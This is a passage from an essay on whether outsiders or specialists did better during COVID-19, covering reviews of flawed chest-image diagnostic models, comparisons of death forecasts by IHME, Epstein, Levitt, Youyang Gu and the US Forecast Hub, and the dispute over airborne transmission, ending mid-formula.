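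Each of these examples concerns only a single image or pair, and the models were not completely useless. When the team trained a second kind of network to make negative images look positive, the network clouded the lungs as well as changing the letters, so the images did contain real signs of disease that a network could find. But even the AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76 may overstate the models' performance. Patients' positions differed between positives and negatives in much the same way in both collections, so that shortcut would have kept working in the test at new hospitals.

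### The review by Roberts and colleagues

Roberts and colleagues searched for every paper and preprint released between 1 January and 3 October 2020 that presented a new machine-learning model for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest images. They then narrowed the papers down in stages. Nature Machine Intelligence published the final version of their review in 2021.

| Stage | Papers remaining |
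| --- | --- |
| Search results | 2,212 |
| After removing duplicates | 2,150 |
| Relevant title or abstract | 415 |
| Relevant after reading the full text | 320 |
| Documented well enough for detailed review | 62 |

Press accounts give different totals because they count papers at different stages of the review. The team found 415 papers that seemed relevant from the title or abstract, and MIT Technology Review reported that it had looked at 415 tools and found none fit for clinical use. The team excluded 95 of these papers after reading the full text. That left 320, which corresponds to the "more than 300" models in the University of Cambridge's announcement. The team assessed the risk of bias in only 62 papers.

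The last cut removed 258 papers, mostly because they left out information needed to repeat the work. Of the 215 rejected papers on deep learning, 61% did not properly explain how the researchers had chosen the final model, and 58% did not explain how they had prepared the images. Roberts and colleagues stress that the cut tested documentation rather than quality, and that it excluded some good papers from prominent journals such as Radiology and Cell. It is therefore well established that none of the 62 models was ready for patients, but less certain that the 258 rejected papers all had the same flaws.

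The 62 papers should, if anything, have been better than average, since their authors had described what they did. Yet 55 were at high risk of bias in at least one respect, and the other seven had an unclear risk in at least one. The risk was worst in the choice of patients, where 45 papers were at high risk and only six at low risk. In 48 papers, the researchers had tested the model only on images from the source used for training. Another 13 reported a test on outside data, including the one whose outside data was actually the training data. Only 13 teams had published their code.

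Many of the samples were also small. Of the 32 diagnostic models for which the reviewers could count the training images, 19 were trained on fewer than 2,000. Reported accuracy was still high, between 88% and 99% for the most successful types of network on X-rays. Given the results of DeGrave and colleagues' test, such figures are weak evidence of how a model would perform in another hospital.

Roberts and colleagues also found a mistake in reasoning that better images would not have fixed. Some researchers compared their models with PCR, but the diagnoses they treated as correct often came from PCR. Such a comparison can't show that a model is better than PCR, because when PCR missed a case that the model caught, the model would be marked wrong.

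### Prediction models beyond imaging

Wynants and colleagues reviewed a broader group of models, including ones that used age, blood tests and other patient data. The third update of their review covered papers up to 1 July 2020 and included 232 models, 75 of which diagnosed COVID-19 from images. The reviewers rated all 232 at high or unclear risk of bias. They thought two were promising enough to test further, one for diagnosis and one for predicting how patients would fare.

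By the final update in 2022, the total had risen to 731, counting both new models and new evaluations of existing ones. The team had stopped adding diagnostic models because COVID-19 testing had become widely available after the summer of 2020. This removed much of the original reason for diagnosing the disease from scans before the reviewers had found a model they could recommend.

The final update therefore concentrated on 606 new models and outside tests of existing models that predicted who would fall ill or how patients would fare. Wynants and colleagues rated 545 at high risk of bias, 32 as unclear and 29 at low risk. Only seven of those 29 were new models, and the other 22 were outside tests. A few models that did not use imaging, including the QCovid models and the ISARIC4C Deterioration model, performed adequately in sound studies.

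Wynants, an epidemiologist at Maastricht University, told MIT Technology Review that the models were very similar and "they all make the same mistakes". She thought researchers could have achieved more by testing one another's models than by building new ones. This fits Pai's early warning that newcomers would converge on the same few ideas. Some hospitals had used the tools anyway, and Wynants feared that this had harmed patients. She could not find out how much doctors relied on the tools, partly because some hospitals had signed confidentiality agreements with the sellers.

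### How much medical knowledge would have helped

Several of the errors look like ones a doctor would have caught. A radiologist would know that very ill patients often have their X-rays taken lying down, and would be unlikely to mistake a two-year-old's chest for an adult's. The University of Cambridge listed the lack of radiologists and other clinicians as a widespread flaw in the papers that Roberts and colleagues reviewed. Many teams also shrank their scans to 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet photographs, which suggests that they chose the resolution to suit the ready-made network rather than to keep what a doctor needs to see.

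Vega (2021), in *From Hume to Wuhan*, argues that missing medical knowledge also led researchers to set the wrong problem. A typical model assigned each scan to one of a few categories, such as COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal, with probabilities adding up to 100%. A scan from a patient with tuberculosis still had to go into one of these three, because there was no category for "unknown". Nor could the model give two answers for a patient who had both tuberculosis and COVID-19. Vega proposes that a model should first identify the abnormalities in a scan, as a radiologist does, and then combine them with other test results to work out which diseases might be present. Vega convincingly explains how a lack of medical knowledge can spoil a model before training begins, but does not measure how often it did.

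MIT Technology Review reported that many tools came either from AI researchers who lacked the medical expertise to spot flaws in the data or from medical researchers who lacked the mathematical skill to compensate for them. Doctors could also introduce errors when they labelled the images. If a radiologist decides from the scan alone whether a patient has COVID-19, a model trained on that label learns to reproduce any mistakes the radiologist made.

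The two reviews used the same checklist, so their results can be compared, and they give some support to the idea that different groups made different mistakes. Among the imaging papers, 73% were at high risk of bias in the choice of patients, compared with 18% of the 606 models and tests in the final update by Wynants and colleagues. Those models mostly concerned hospital patients, so doctors with access to medical records presumably built many of them. The models' main weakness was the statistical analysis, where 87% were at high risk. A quarter were at low risk in everything except the analysis.

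However, the statistics in the imaging papers were hardly better. Only ten of the 62 had a low risk of bias in the analysis. The others often had too few COVID-19 patients or had tested the model on a single set of held-back images. The reviewers admit that their rule on sample size may not suit deep learning, and two teams may apply the same checklist differently. Still, skill at training networks doesn't seem to have come with much skill at clinical statistics. Janizek told Physics World that network design, the focus of so many papers, had made little difference to performance, while better data had made a large difference. The outsiders' expertise in network design was therefore of limited use for this problem.

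Access to a hospital's own data was not enough to prevent these errors either. About half of the imaging papers used private data, and most of their authors presumably had some contact with the hospitals that supplied it. This helped with the diagnoses, which a PCR or antibody test had confirmed in 24 of the 33 papers with private data. The reviewers could not judge the diagnoses in 30 of the 35 papers with public data. But all 62 papers had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one area.

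A direct test of whether medical knowledge would have prevented these problems would compare teams that included a clinician with teams that did not, preferably teams using the same images in the same months. Neither Roberts and colleagues nor Wynants and colleagues divided the papers this way. Driggs guessed that working more closely with clinicians and sharing models openly would together solve "maybe 50%" of the problems his team had found. His informed guess combines the two remedies, so the share that medical knowledge alone would have prevented is unknown.

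Poor data and haste are the main alternative explanations. In March 2020 even an experienced team would have struggled to find enough COVID-19 scans, and Roberts and colleagues attribute the use of obviously unsuitable images to the urgency of the crisis. But neither poor data nor haste explains why so few researchers tested their models on data from other sources once they could. By September 2020, DeGrave and colleagues had exposed the problem using only public images and ordinary hardware.

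Zech and colleagues, most of whom worked in hospitals or medical schools, had also warned in 2018 that networks could recognize which hospital a scan came from. Researchers had already combined images from different sources in work on tuberculosis and skin disease, and Wynants described the faults as ones "we've been dragging along for some time". So people who arrived in 2020 were not responsible for all of these faults, and experience in medical AI did not guarantee that researchers would avoid them. The knowledge that mattered most combined medicine and mathematics. Someone who knew the earlier work on medical images would have asked at once where the positive and negative scans came from, and Levy and Varley think trespassers usually lack this sort of caution.

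### Medical imaging models after 2020

Some later COVID-19 models performed better, though they still lost accuracy in new settings. The model in *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* (2022) had an AUC of 0.925 on held-out images from its own source, and 0.839 and 0.798 on two outside sets. On the images from its own source, it was right 77% of the time, while seven radiologists averaged 52%. It also identified 17 of 38 infected patients whose X-rays hospital radiologists had originally called normal, while none of the seven radiologists found more than two. The model may have detected signs too faint for people to see, but the earlier failures make it reasonable to suspect a shortcut as well.

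Models can also get worse over time. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (2023) tested an existing model on a larger, more recent set of X-rays, and the model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The paper considered whether vaccination, severity of illness and patients' ages might have contributed.

More recent evidence from medical imaging more broadly is encouraging but thin. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review from October 2025, covered six studies of models tested outside the setting where researchers had developed them. Most of the drops in performance were small. A model that distinguished COVID-19 from influenza and normal lungs on CT scans went from an AUC of 0.91 to 0.90, and one for prostate cancer went from 0.95 to 0.91. A model that found multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans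 had an AUC of 0.93 in outside tests when its training data included artificially generated images and 0.84 when it did not.

These results show that a model can work in a new hospital and the choice of training data still makes a large difference. Six studies are too few to show how common the old faults remain, especially since researchers who test a model elsewhere are probably more careful than those who don't.

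## Outsiders who forecast cases and deaths

Forecasts of deaths are easier to check than the chest-scan models, which had to be tested at other hospitals before it was clear how badly they could fail. Death forecasts are also far easier to check than economists' estimates of a policy's effect, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy. This makes death forecasts the fairest way to compare outsiders with specialists, especially when both predicted the same quantity in the same week.

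In the spring of 2020, outsiders made some of the worst forecasts and at least one of the best. Once the US government began collecting forecasts every week, some outsiders and some specialists ranked near the top, and others from both groups ranked near the bottom.

### Fitting a curve and modelling infection

One way to forecast deaths is to choose a curve with roughly the shape of past epidemics, fit it to the deaths so far, and use the rest of the curve as the forecast. This method ignores how the disease spreads, and it works for as long as the epidemic follows the curve.

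The other way is to simulate infection, usually with an SEIR model, which Our World in Data's *How epidemiological models of COVID-19 help us estimate the true number* explains. The model divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and recovered or dead, and moves some of them from one group to the next each day. The result depends heavily on R, the average number of people each infected person infects. For example, 100 infections lead to 200 and then 400 if R is 2, but to 90 and then 81 if R is 0.9.

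The two methods can give very different forecasts for the period after a peak. Suppose R is 2 until a lockdown and 0.9 afterwards. Infections double with each round of transmission before the lockdown but take more than six rounds to halve after it, so about four fifths of all infections come after the peak. Infections would fall as fast as they had risen only if the lockdown cut R to 0.5.

### IHME's forecasts in the spring of 2020

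The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington was an established center for health statistics but new to epidemic forecasting. It released its first American forecast on 26 March 2020, to help hospitals plan, and within days the White House was citing it. IHME fitted a curve. It assumed that deaths in each state would follow the formula

deaths by day t = (p ÷ 2) × [1 + erf(α × (t − β))]

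where p is the final total, β is the day on which daily deaths peak, and α sets how steeply the curve climbs. The error function, erf, is a standard function that rises from −1 to 1 and is 0 when t equals β. Daily deaths then follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, as Lohr, in *Revisiting COVID-19 Model Predictions from April*, explains.

On the day of the peak, erf is 0 and deaths so far are half of p, so a state with 30,000 deaths by its peak must end with 60,000. If daily deaths fell half as fast as they had risen, another 60,000 people would die after the peak, for a total of 90,000, but no choice of p, α and β allows for this. The national forecast added up states with different peak dates, so it did not have to be symmetric. In April, IHME also began blending several bell curves to allow for flatter or lopsided peaks.

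It is hard to predict an epidemic's final death toll from deaths before the peak. IHME therefore relied on data from places further into their epidemics, above all Wuhan, where the first wave had already ended under a very strict lockdown. The table shows IHME's successive forecasts of how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by about the start of August.

| Forecast released | Central estimate | Range |
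| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 |
| Early April | 81,766 | 49,431 to 136,401 |
| Late April | 72,433 | about 60,000 to 115,000 |
| 4 May, new method | 134,475 | 95,092 to 242,890 |

The actual count was 158,000 on 6 August, according to IHME (2020). The first range was just wide enough to include a similar figure. As more data came in, IHME narrowed the range until it no longer included one.

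The forecast of 8 April was the most optimistic, at about 60,000 deaths. New Deal democrat (2020), a pseudonymous economics blogger, noted that it put the peak on that day and had deaths falling to 1,000 a day by the end of April and to zero by the end of May. The range also narrowed the further ahead the forecast went, which the blogger thought "fundamentally wrong". It narrowed because the method used bell curves, which all end near zero, so even curves that differed for April were close together by June.

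The United States passed 60,000 deaths on 29 April, more than three months earlier than IHME had forecast, according to a report by the health news site Stat that the Cato Institute quotes. In the week from 4 to 11 May another 11,757 people died, or about 1,700 a day.

### The critics, a defense and the change of method

Specialists had seen the problem in time. On 14 April, in *Caution Warranted*, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) described IHME's forecasts as coming from "a statistical model with no epidemiologic basis". They compared the method to Farr's law, the old idea that epidemics rise and fall along a bell curve, and warned that the epidemic would depart from the curve if a second wave followed the easing of restrictions. They also objected that IHME assumed distancing policies worked equally well everywhere. China had imposed its restrictions after only 17 deaths and South Korea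 had tested very widely, so neither was a good guide to the United States.

Their complaint that the forecasts were volatile was weaker. It was based on the figure for New York, which rose from 10,243 deaths to 15,546 in three days, but the second figure was well within the first forecast's range of 5,167 to 26,444. The other criticisms held up. Theo Vos, a professor of health metrics at IHME, told KQED that month that the team was becoming more confident in the shape of the curve, but IHME replaced the method within three weeks.

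*How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (Schroeder 2021) offers the best defense of the April version. In a heading on its website, IHME said that the projections assumed full social distancing through May, including strict stay-at-home orders and the closure of all schools and non-essential businesses. Many states never imposed all of these measures. Schroeder reads the projections as estimates of what would happen if they did, in which case the 107,000 deaths by the end of May can't prove the figure of 60,000 wrong. The difference might even measure how many deaths resulted from weaker restrictions. Schroeder is a philosopher who had been a visiting fellow at IHME and had published with its director, Christopher Murray. He concedes that Murray himself called the figure a forecast.

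This is a fair criticism of how politicians and reporters used the number, but it does not justify the curve, because IHME's forecasts were also too low where the condition held. On 15 April, IHME forecast 21,130 deaths by August in Italy, which had a strict national lockdown. Italy had 24,648 deaths by 21 April.

On 4 May IHME (2020) announced a hybrid that combined the curve with a transmission model, so that a rise in contacts could now raise its forecast of deaths. The new estimate of 134,475 American deaths was about 15% below the eventual count, which fell within the model's range. GeekWire pointed out that even the bottom of that range was far above the estimate from a few days earlier. But the hybrid forecast 17,201 deaths in its first week, nearly 50% more than the true number.

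IHME's staff were very good statisticians, and the mathematics of the bell curve was correct. But they were wrong about something epidemic modelers took for granted, that an epidemic under partial control declines slowly. Levy and Varley's account of trespassing predicts this kind of mistake.

### Richard Epstein's 500 deaths

Richard Epstein of New York University was the legal scholar who predicted "about 500" deaths in Ballantyne and Dunning's example. He had no medical or epidemiological training, though he had worked on research on the spread of AIDS, according to Reason's *Richard Epstein Cops to a 'Stupid Gaffe' in Controversial Coronavirus Essay*. He made the prediction in an essay on 16 March 2020, when 67 Americans had died, and expected fewer than 50,000 deaths worldwide. Officials in the Trump administration passed the essay around.

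Epstein gave several reasons for optimism in the essay, which the Hoover Institution (2020) has kept online with its corrections. He argued that people would become more careful, warmer weather would help, and the virus would weaken because its deadliest strains would kill their hosts before spreading. The point about behavior was reasonable, and an epidemiologist can include it in a transmission model by lowering R. But for the forecast to come true, the virus had to weaken within weeks, and Epstein did not estimate how long that would take or show a calculation that led to 500.

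American deaths reached 592 by 24 March. Epstein told Reason that his forecast was "a stupid gaffe" and should have been 5,000, although his column that week had suggested 2,000 to 2,500. Hoover then printed a correction that muddled the numbers, and had to fix it in April. Epstein told The New Yorker, in an interview quoted by Boing Boing (2020), that the next week or so would be informative and that he would be "much more compromised" if deaths continued to explode.

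Legal Planet's *Richard Epstein Strikes Again* (2020) noted that by 23 April the American death toll had reached 50,000, the most Epstein had forecast for the whole world. By then he was calling for an immediate end to distancing, and he still considered his estimate more accurate than the early ones in the millions. Those estimates described an epidemic that nobody tried to stop, so the comparison does little to support his. By August even his corrected figure of 5,000 American deaths was too low by a factor of more than 30.

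Epstein's omission of a zero was less serious than his reliance on an untested theory, which he kept in the corrected forecast and even after deaths had far exceeded what it allowed. Dorf (2020) returned to the episode in *Richard Epstein's Laffer Curve of Death* in November, when American cases and deaths were setting daily records.

### Michael Levitt's four weeks

Michael Levitt, a Stanford structural biologist who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, predicted that China's outbreak would level off at around 80,000 cases. The Hill reported in March 2020 that he had been right. He then expected other countries to do well too, and that month he told Israel's prime minister that he would be surprised to see ten deaths there.

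Levitt worked mainly from trends in the published numbers. His success with China may have misled him in the same way that Wuhan misled IHME, because a very severe lockdown had ended the outbreak there after a single wave. Someone who extrapolated from China would expect epidemics elsewhere to end after one wave too.

On 25 July 2020 Levitt wrote on Twitter that COVID-19 in the United States would "be done in 4 weeks with a total reported death below 170,000". He said the epidemic would be over when deaths from all causes had returned to their normal level for a week. After the date had passed, he told UnHerd (2020) that deaths were still about 5,000 a week above normal, so the prediction had failed his own test. He said that it had "fared less well than I hoped" and that he should have given a range instead of a single number. The official toll eventually reached 1.1 million. In the same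 interview he said he did not expect a winter wave "of any substance", but the following winter brought one of the largest surges of the pandemic.

Levitt said that for Israel he should have predicted excess deaths (deaths beyond the usual number) rather than recorded COVID-19 deaths. Israel had a few hundred fewer deaths than in 2019. But he acknowledged that a comparison with 2017 or 2018 gave about 1,000 excess deaths, and suggested that something other than the virus might have caused them. Choosing the measure and the comparison year afterwards makes a forecast hard to prove wrong.

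*'No regrets' over Covid scepticism, says Nobelist Michael Levitt* (Times Higher Education, 2023) reports that three years later Levitt regretted little except his July prediction. He argued that many of the victims would soon have died anyway, and that his view would prove much closer to the truth than that of Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College London epidemiologist. Ferguson's team had estimated 2.2 million American deaths if nobody took precautions. People did take precautions, so the estimate can't be checked against the actual toll.

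### How Youyang Gu's model worked

Youyang Gu, a data scientist in his mid-twenties, had a master's degree in electrical engineering and computer science from MIT and no training in epidemiology. He became interested in forecasting because the Imperial and IHME figures were so far apart, according to Magzter's *Youyang Gu Covids Data Superstar*. He began publishing forecasts at the start of April 2020, working alone.

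Gu used a standard SEIR model and accepted the specialists' consensus that symptoms appeared about five days after infection and that people were infectious for about seven days. Other quantities were unknown and differed from place to place, including the share of infected people who died and the value of R at the start, after people began keeping their distance, and after reopening.

He found these by trial and error, as he describes in *COVID-19 Death Forecasting*. For each region, his program simulated the epidemic day by day with many combinations of values and kept the combinations whose simulated deaths best matched the reported deaths. This method, called a grid search, is one of the simplest in machine learning.

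As a simplified example that ignores the delay between infection and death, suppose a region reports 100, 150 and 220 deaths in three successive rounds of infection. The program starts from 100 deaths, tries three values of R, and adds up the squared errors for each.

| R | Simulated deaths | Sum of squared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | 100, 140, 196 | 100 + 576 = 676 |
| 1.5 | 100, 150, 225 | 0 + 25 = 25 |
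| 1.6 | 100, 160, 256 | 100 + 1,296 = 1,396 |

It would choose 1.5 and use that value to simulate the following rounds. Gu's real search covered several quantities at once, including when R had begun to fall and how steeply. As expected, it found a steeper fall in New York than in Sweden. His only inputs were daily deaths and population figures, and he told il manifesto that a laptop could produce all the forecasts in under half an hour.

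Gu's method let deaths fall more slowly than they had risen. If reported deaths were declining slowly, the search settled on an R just below 1, which gave the forecast a long tail. He also assumed that R would rise when states reopened. New Deal democrat reported that on 27 April Gu's model showed a gradual decline through May, a mild second wave in the summer, and about 150,000 American deaths by August. That death toll was within about 5% of the count in early August. IHME was then forecasting about 72,000. For the week in May when IHME's new hybrid overshot badly, Gu projected 10,676 deaths, about 9% too few.

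In mid-April, New York City added nearly 5,000 probable deaths to its count and then stopped reporting them, and Gu's forecasts for New York over the next few weeks were too high. A search that uses only the death count can't distinguish a change in reporting from a change in the epidemic. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published his forecasts, but much of his reputation for accuracy rests on scores he calculated himself.

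Still, unlike Epstein and Levitt, Gu did not need his own theory about the virus, because he had borrowed one from epidemiologists. He told il manifesto that few infectious disease experts were likely to know machine learning, which was his contribution. In Ballantyne's terms, he brought a skill that applied in the new field and took the evidence from people who had it.

### The specialists' forecasts that spring

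Specialists also had trouble forecasting the same weeks. Legal Planet's *Are the Coronavirus Models Too Pessimistic?* (2020) compared published forecasts of total American deaths with the actual number. The groups at Columbia, Northeastern and the University of Texas included experienced epidemic modelers.

| Forecast listed | Target date | Columbia | Northeastern | Texas | IHME | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
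| 14 April | 18 April | 31,000 | 36,000 | none | 34,000 | 39,000 |
| 14 April | 25 April | 51,000 | 47,000 | none | 44,000 | 54,000 |
| 21 April | 25 April | 55,000 | 55,000 | 46,000 | 52,000 | 54,000 |

IHME was the furthest off in only one of the three rows. Columbia did worse than IHME in the first row, over four days, and better in the second, over eleven. On 21 April, Texas forecast 58,000 for 16 May, IHME 66,000, Northeastern 69,000 and Columbia 102,000. The count had already passed 80,000 by 11 May, so every forecast except Columbia's was much too low.

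The table covers only a few weeks, and some forecasts were several days old when they were listed. It shows that people who had spent years modeling epidemics could also be off by a fifth over a few days. It doesn't show that IHME's method was as good as the others, because the bell curve caused most of its errors over months.

### The Forecast Hub

In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst began collecting forecasts in a single format at the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Anyone could submit forecasts, using any method. More than 90 teams from universities, government and industry took part, along with some individuals, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

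*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on their forecasts of weekly deaths, one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The forecasters had to give ranges as well as a single number, and the score takes both into account. Each range scores its width, plus a penalty if the true number falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 50% chance that deaths will be between 40 and 60, and the number turns out to be 30. The width is 20, and the penalty for a 50% range is four times the miss of 10, so the score is 60. A range of 25 to 60 would have scored 35. Forecasters therefore get worse scores both for being overconfident and for giving needlessly wide ranges.

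Cramer and colleagues then compared each model with a simple baseline, which predicted that deaths in each coming week would be the same as in the last one. They scored the models relative to the baseline, adjusting for how hard each team's forecasts were, so that the baseline scores 1 and a model with half its error scores 0.5. Of the 26 models other than the baseline and the Hub's own combined forecast, 17 beat the baseline.

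The combined forecast, or ensemble, had the best score, 0.61. For most of the period it was the median of all eligible forecasts. It was seldom the most accurate for any one state and week, but it was in the top half more than three quarters of the time, and it was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. Combining forecasts helps because one team's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. But it can't correct an error that all the teams make, and the models as a group were too low when deaths were rising and too high when deaths were falling.

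### Where outsiders ranked

Cramer and colleagues did not break down the scores by the teams' backgrounds, but the affiliations in their author list allow a rough sorting. The table shows the ensemble, the baseline and some of the models whose makers' backgrounds are easiest to identify.

| Model | Makers | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble | All eligible teams | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | Computer science and public health researchers | 0.63 |
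| Karlen-pypm | A physicist, Dean Karlen | 0.64 |
| OliverWyman-Navigator | A management consultancy | 0.72 |
| CovidComplete | A software engineer, Steve McConnell | 0.74 |
| MOBS-GLEAM | Epidemic modelers at Northeastern | 0.77 |
| IHME-SEIR | IHME, after its change of method | 0.79 |
| CU-select | Epidemic modelers at Columbia | 0.92 |
| CovidSP | Infectious disease epidemiologists, mainly at Johns Hopkins | 0.99 |
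| Baseline | None | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | Computer scientists | 1.37 |
| epiforecasts | London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine | 3.17 |

Outsiders did at least as well as specialists by this rough count. Seven individual models scored 0.75 or lower. Karlen, McConnell and the consultancy made three of them, and researchers in engineering or computing departments made three more, although some of these researchers had worked on epidemics before. A model from one of the world's leading centers for modeling infectious disease had the worst score.

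That last score should be read with care, because the London group's 95% ranges contained the true number 87% of the time, a better record than most teams had. Its very poor average probably came from a few enormous errors rather than from being wrong every week.

The UCLA computer scientists had the more usual problem of overconfidence. Their 95% ranges contained the true figure only 31% of the time. Their leader, Quanquan Gu (a different person from Youyang Gu), had said in a UCLA article that the model was more accurate than most, which may have been true of its early forecasts. Teams' assessments of their own models are hard to rely on because each team can choose the measure. For example, Mehta and Hong (2023) report that their machine-learning model beat the others in the Hub, but they used national figures, while Cramer and colleagues' main ranking uses state figures. McConnell put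 the average error of one early set of forecasts at 7%, but that was for total deaths, which are easier to forecast because most of them have already happened.

The type of model does not explain the ranking either. Cramer and colleagues found that the best performers included both transmission models and mainly statistical ones, and that models using extra data, such as people's movements, did not always score well. Predicting deaths a few weeks ahead depends heavily on handling noisy data and stating uncertainty accurately, and physicists and engineers may have had as much practice at that as epidemiologists. Knowledge of how epidemics behave should matter more over longer periods. IHME's forecast of 8 April, for example, went wrong mostly in the months after the peak. The Hub's main comparison does not test such long forecasts, because it stops at four weeks.

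The outsiders in the Hub were also unusual. Cramer and colleagues included only teams that had submitted complete forecasts in at least 47 of the 79 weeks, which excluded Youyang Gu, who stopped forecasting deaths in October 2020. Teams that stayed that long had seen dozens of their own errors and had had time to correct them. Epstein and Levitt, by contrast, made their best-known predictions in an essay and a tweet, without ranges. The Hub's results are good evidence that outsiders can match specialists at short-term forecasting when they commit to it and get a score every week, but they provide very little evidence about outsiders who publish a single forecast.

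## Aerosol scientists and the dispute over airborne spread

Outsiders did about as well as specialists in short-term forecasting, and they corrected specialists in the dispute over how the virus spreads. The specialists in that dispute worked in infection control, the branch of medicine that tries to stop diseases spreading, especially in hospitals. Many of their critics studied aerosols, which are particles small enough to float in air, and argued that these particles carried the virus. But a team of atmospheric chemists who also knew a great deal about aerosols reached a similar conclusion in June 2020 by a method that epidemiologists rejected within a day.

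### The droplet view

In early 2020 most health agencies held that respiratory viruses spread mainly in large droplets. On this view, an infected person coughs or sneezes, and some droplets land on another person's eyes, nose or mouth, or on a surface that people touch. The rest fall to the ground within a meter or two. Official guidelines called particles larger than 5 micrometers droplets and smaller ones aerosols. Aerosols could float farther, but the agencies thought they mattered for only a few diseases, such as measles and tuberculosis.

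The distinction affected what people did to protect themselves. Keeping a distance, washing hands and wiping surfaces make sense against droplets. If the virus floats in the air, people also need fresh air, filters and tightly fitting masks, and standing two meters apart in a stuffy room may not be enough.

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended N95 respirators, which filter out fine particles, for health workers only during certain procedures, such as putting a tube down a patient's throat. In late March 2020, the WHO posted "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne" on social media and called claims to the contrary misinformation, according to *How did we get here* (Randall, Ewing and colleagues, 2021).

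### How long particles stay in the air

A small particle falling through still air soon reaches a steady speed, at which air resistance balances gravity. Wang, Prather and colleagues (2021), in *Airborne transmission of respiratory viruses*, calculate it from Stokes' law:

falling speed = (d² × g × ρ × C) ÷ (18 × η)

Here d is the particle's diameter, g is the acceleration due to gravity, ρ is the particle's density and η is the viscosity of air. C is a correction that matters only for very small particles. The table shows how long particles of three sizes take to fall 1.5 meters, roughly the height of a standing adult's mouth.

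| Diameter | Time to fall 1.5 meters in still air |
| --- | --- |
| 100 micrometers | 5 seconds |
| 5 micrometers | 33 minutes |
| 1 micrometer | 12.2 hours |

The times differ so much because a particle's falling speed is proportional to the square of its diameter. A 5-micrometer particle is 20 times narrower than a 100-micrometer one, so it falls 400 times more slowly and takes about 33 minutes instead of 5 seconds. The same rule gives nearly 14 hours for a 1-micrometer particle, though the true time is a little shorter because a particle that small slips more easily between air molecules.

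A particle at the official dividing line stays in the air for about 33 minutes. It falls at less than a millimeter per second, while the air in a room, according to Randall and colleagues, moves at a few centimeters per second or more. At 5 centimeters per second, air travels about 100 meters in 33 minutes, so even a faint draft could carry the particle all over the room before it landed. Wang and colleagues would put the line at 100 micrometers, because particles up to that size can stay in the air for at least five seconds, travel more than a meter and be inhaled.

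Droplets also shrink as they dry, reaching 20 to 40% of their original diameter within seconds unless the air is very humid. A 50-micrometer droplet would take 20 seconds to fall at its original size, but two to eight minutes once it has dried to between 10 and 20 micrometers.

These calculations show where particles go, but not whether they infect anyone. A 100-micrometer droplet has 8,000 times the volume of a 5-micrometer particle. If the virus were evenly spread through the fluid, one large droplet could carry as much of it as thousands of small particles. Wang and colleagues reply that speech produces 100 to 1,000 times as many particles below 100 micrometers as above it. They also cite measurements of patients' breath in which the smaller particles held a disproportionate amount of the virus. But many of those measurements detected only genetic material, which can come from dead virus,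 and nobody knew how much live virus a person had to inhale to fall ill.

The physics was enough to refute the claim that every particle larger than 5 micrometers falls to the ground within two meters, but it could not establish how most people were catching COVID-19.

### The open letter and the reply

In July 2020 Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an open letter on the airborne spread of COVID-19, with 239 signatories. Morawska is a physicist at Queensland University of Technology who studies indoor air, and Milton works on environmental medicine and airborne microbes at the University of Maryland's school of public health. The signatories came from 32 countries and wanted the WHO to revise its recommendations, according to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, a study of Canadian press coverage. The WHO replied that the evidence was unconvincing.

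A few weeks later, members of WHO's expert group on infection control published a fuller defense. They wrote that clinical and epidemiological reports pointed to droplets and contact as the main routes and did "not support significant airborne transmission". *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, a sociological study very critical of the group, calls the sources they cited for this remarkably sparse. The three sources covered infections within one family, one hospital case with no virus in the air samples, and one flight on which nobody caught the disease.

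None of this is strong evidence against airborne spread. Family members touch the same door handles, but they also breathe the same air. Air sampling often destroys the virus, and researchers who used gentler equipment later recovered live virus from air. The flight is also uninformative. Wang and colleagues note that about 10 to 20% of infected people caused 80 to 90% of later infections, so most infected passengers would infect few people or nobody, however the virus spread.

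One of the sceptics' better arguments was that COVID-19 seemed much less contagious in early 2020 than measles, the best-known airborne disease. Each measles case leads to 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, and the difference is hard to explain if the two diseases spread in the same way. But tuberculosis spreads only through the air, and estimates for it range from 0.26 to 4.3 new infections per case. An airborne disease can evidently be only mildly contagious if, for example, patients exhale little of the microbe or it dies quickly.

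Most people seemed to catch the virus from someone close to them. Sceptics could also cite this as support for the droplet view, but it fits both views, because floating particles are most concentrated near the person who exhales them, much like cigarette smoke. In one model that Wang and colleagues cite, large droplets were the main risk only within 20 centimeters of someone talking or 50 centimeters of someone coughing.

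A third argument was about the consequences of being wrong. Respirators were scarce in 2020, and hospitals could not easily have treated every patient as an airborne risk. This is a good reason to want solid evidence before requiring respirators everywhere, but a much weaker reason not to tell people to open windows. Wang and colleagues complain that agencies demanded far more evidence for airborne spread than for droplet spread. The expert group's three sources suggest that the complaint was fair.

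### Evidence from outbreaks

Wang and colleagues discuss a choir practice that provided early evidence for airborne spread. One person with symptoms attended, and 53 of the 61 people present (87%) became infected. The singers had little face-to-face contact and took care to disinfect their hands, so droplets and shared surfaces were unlikely to explain so many cases.

Researchers analyzed the outbreak with the Wells-Riley model, which estimates the risk of sharing a room with an infectious person:

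share infected = 1 − e^(−I × q × p × t ÷ Q)

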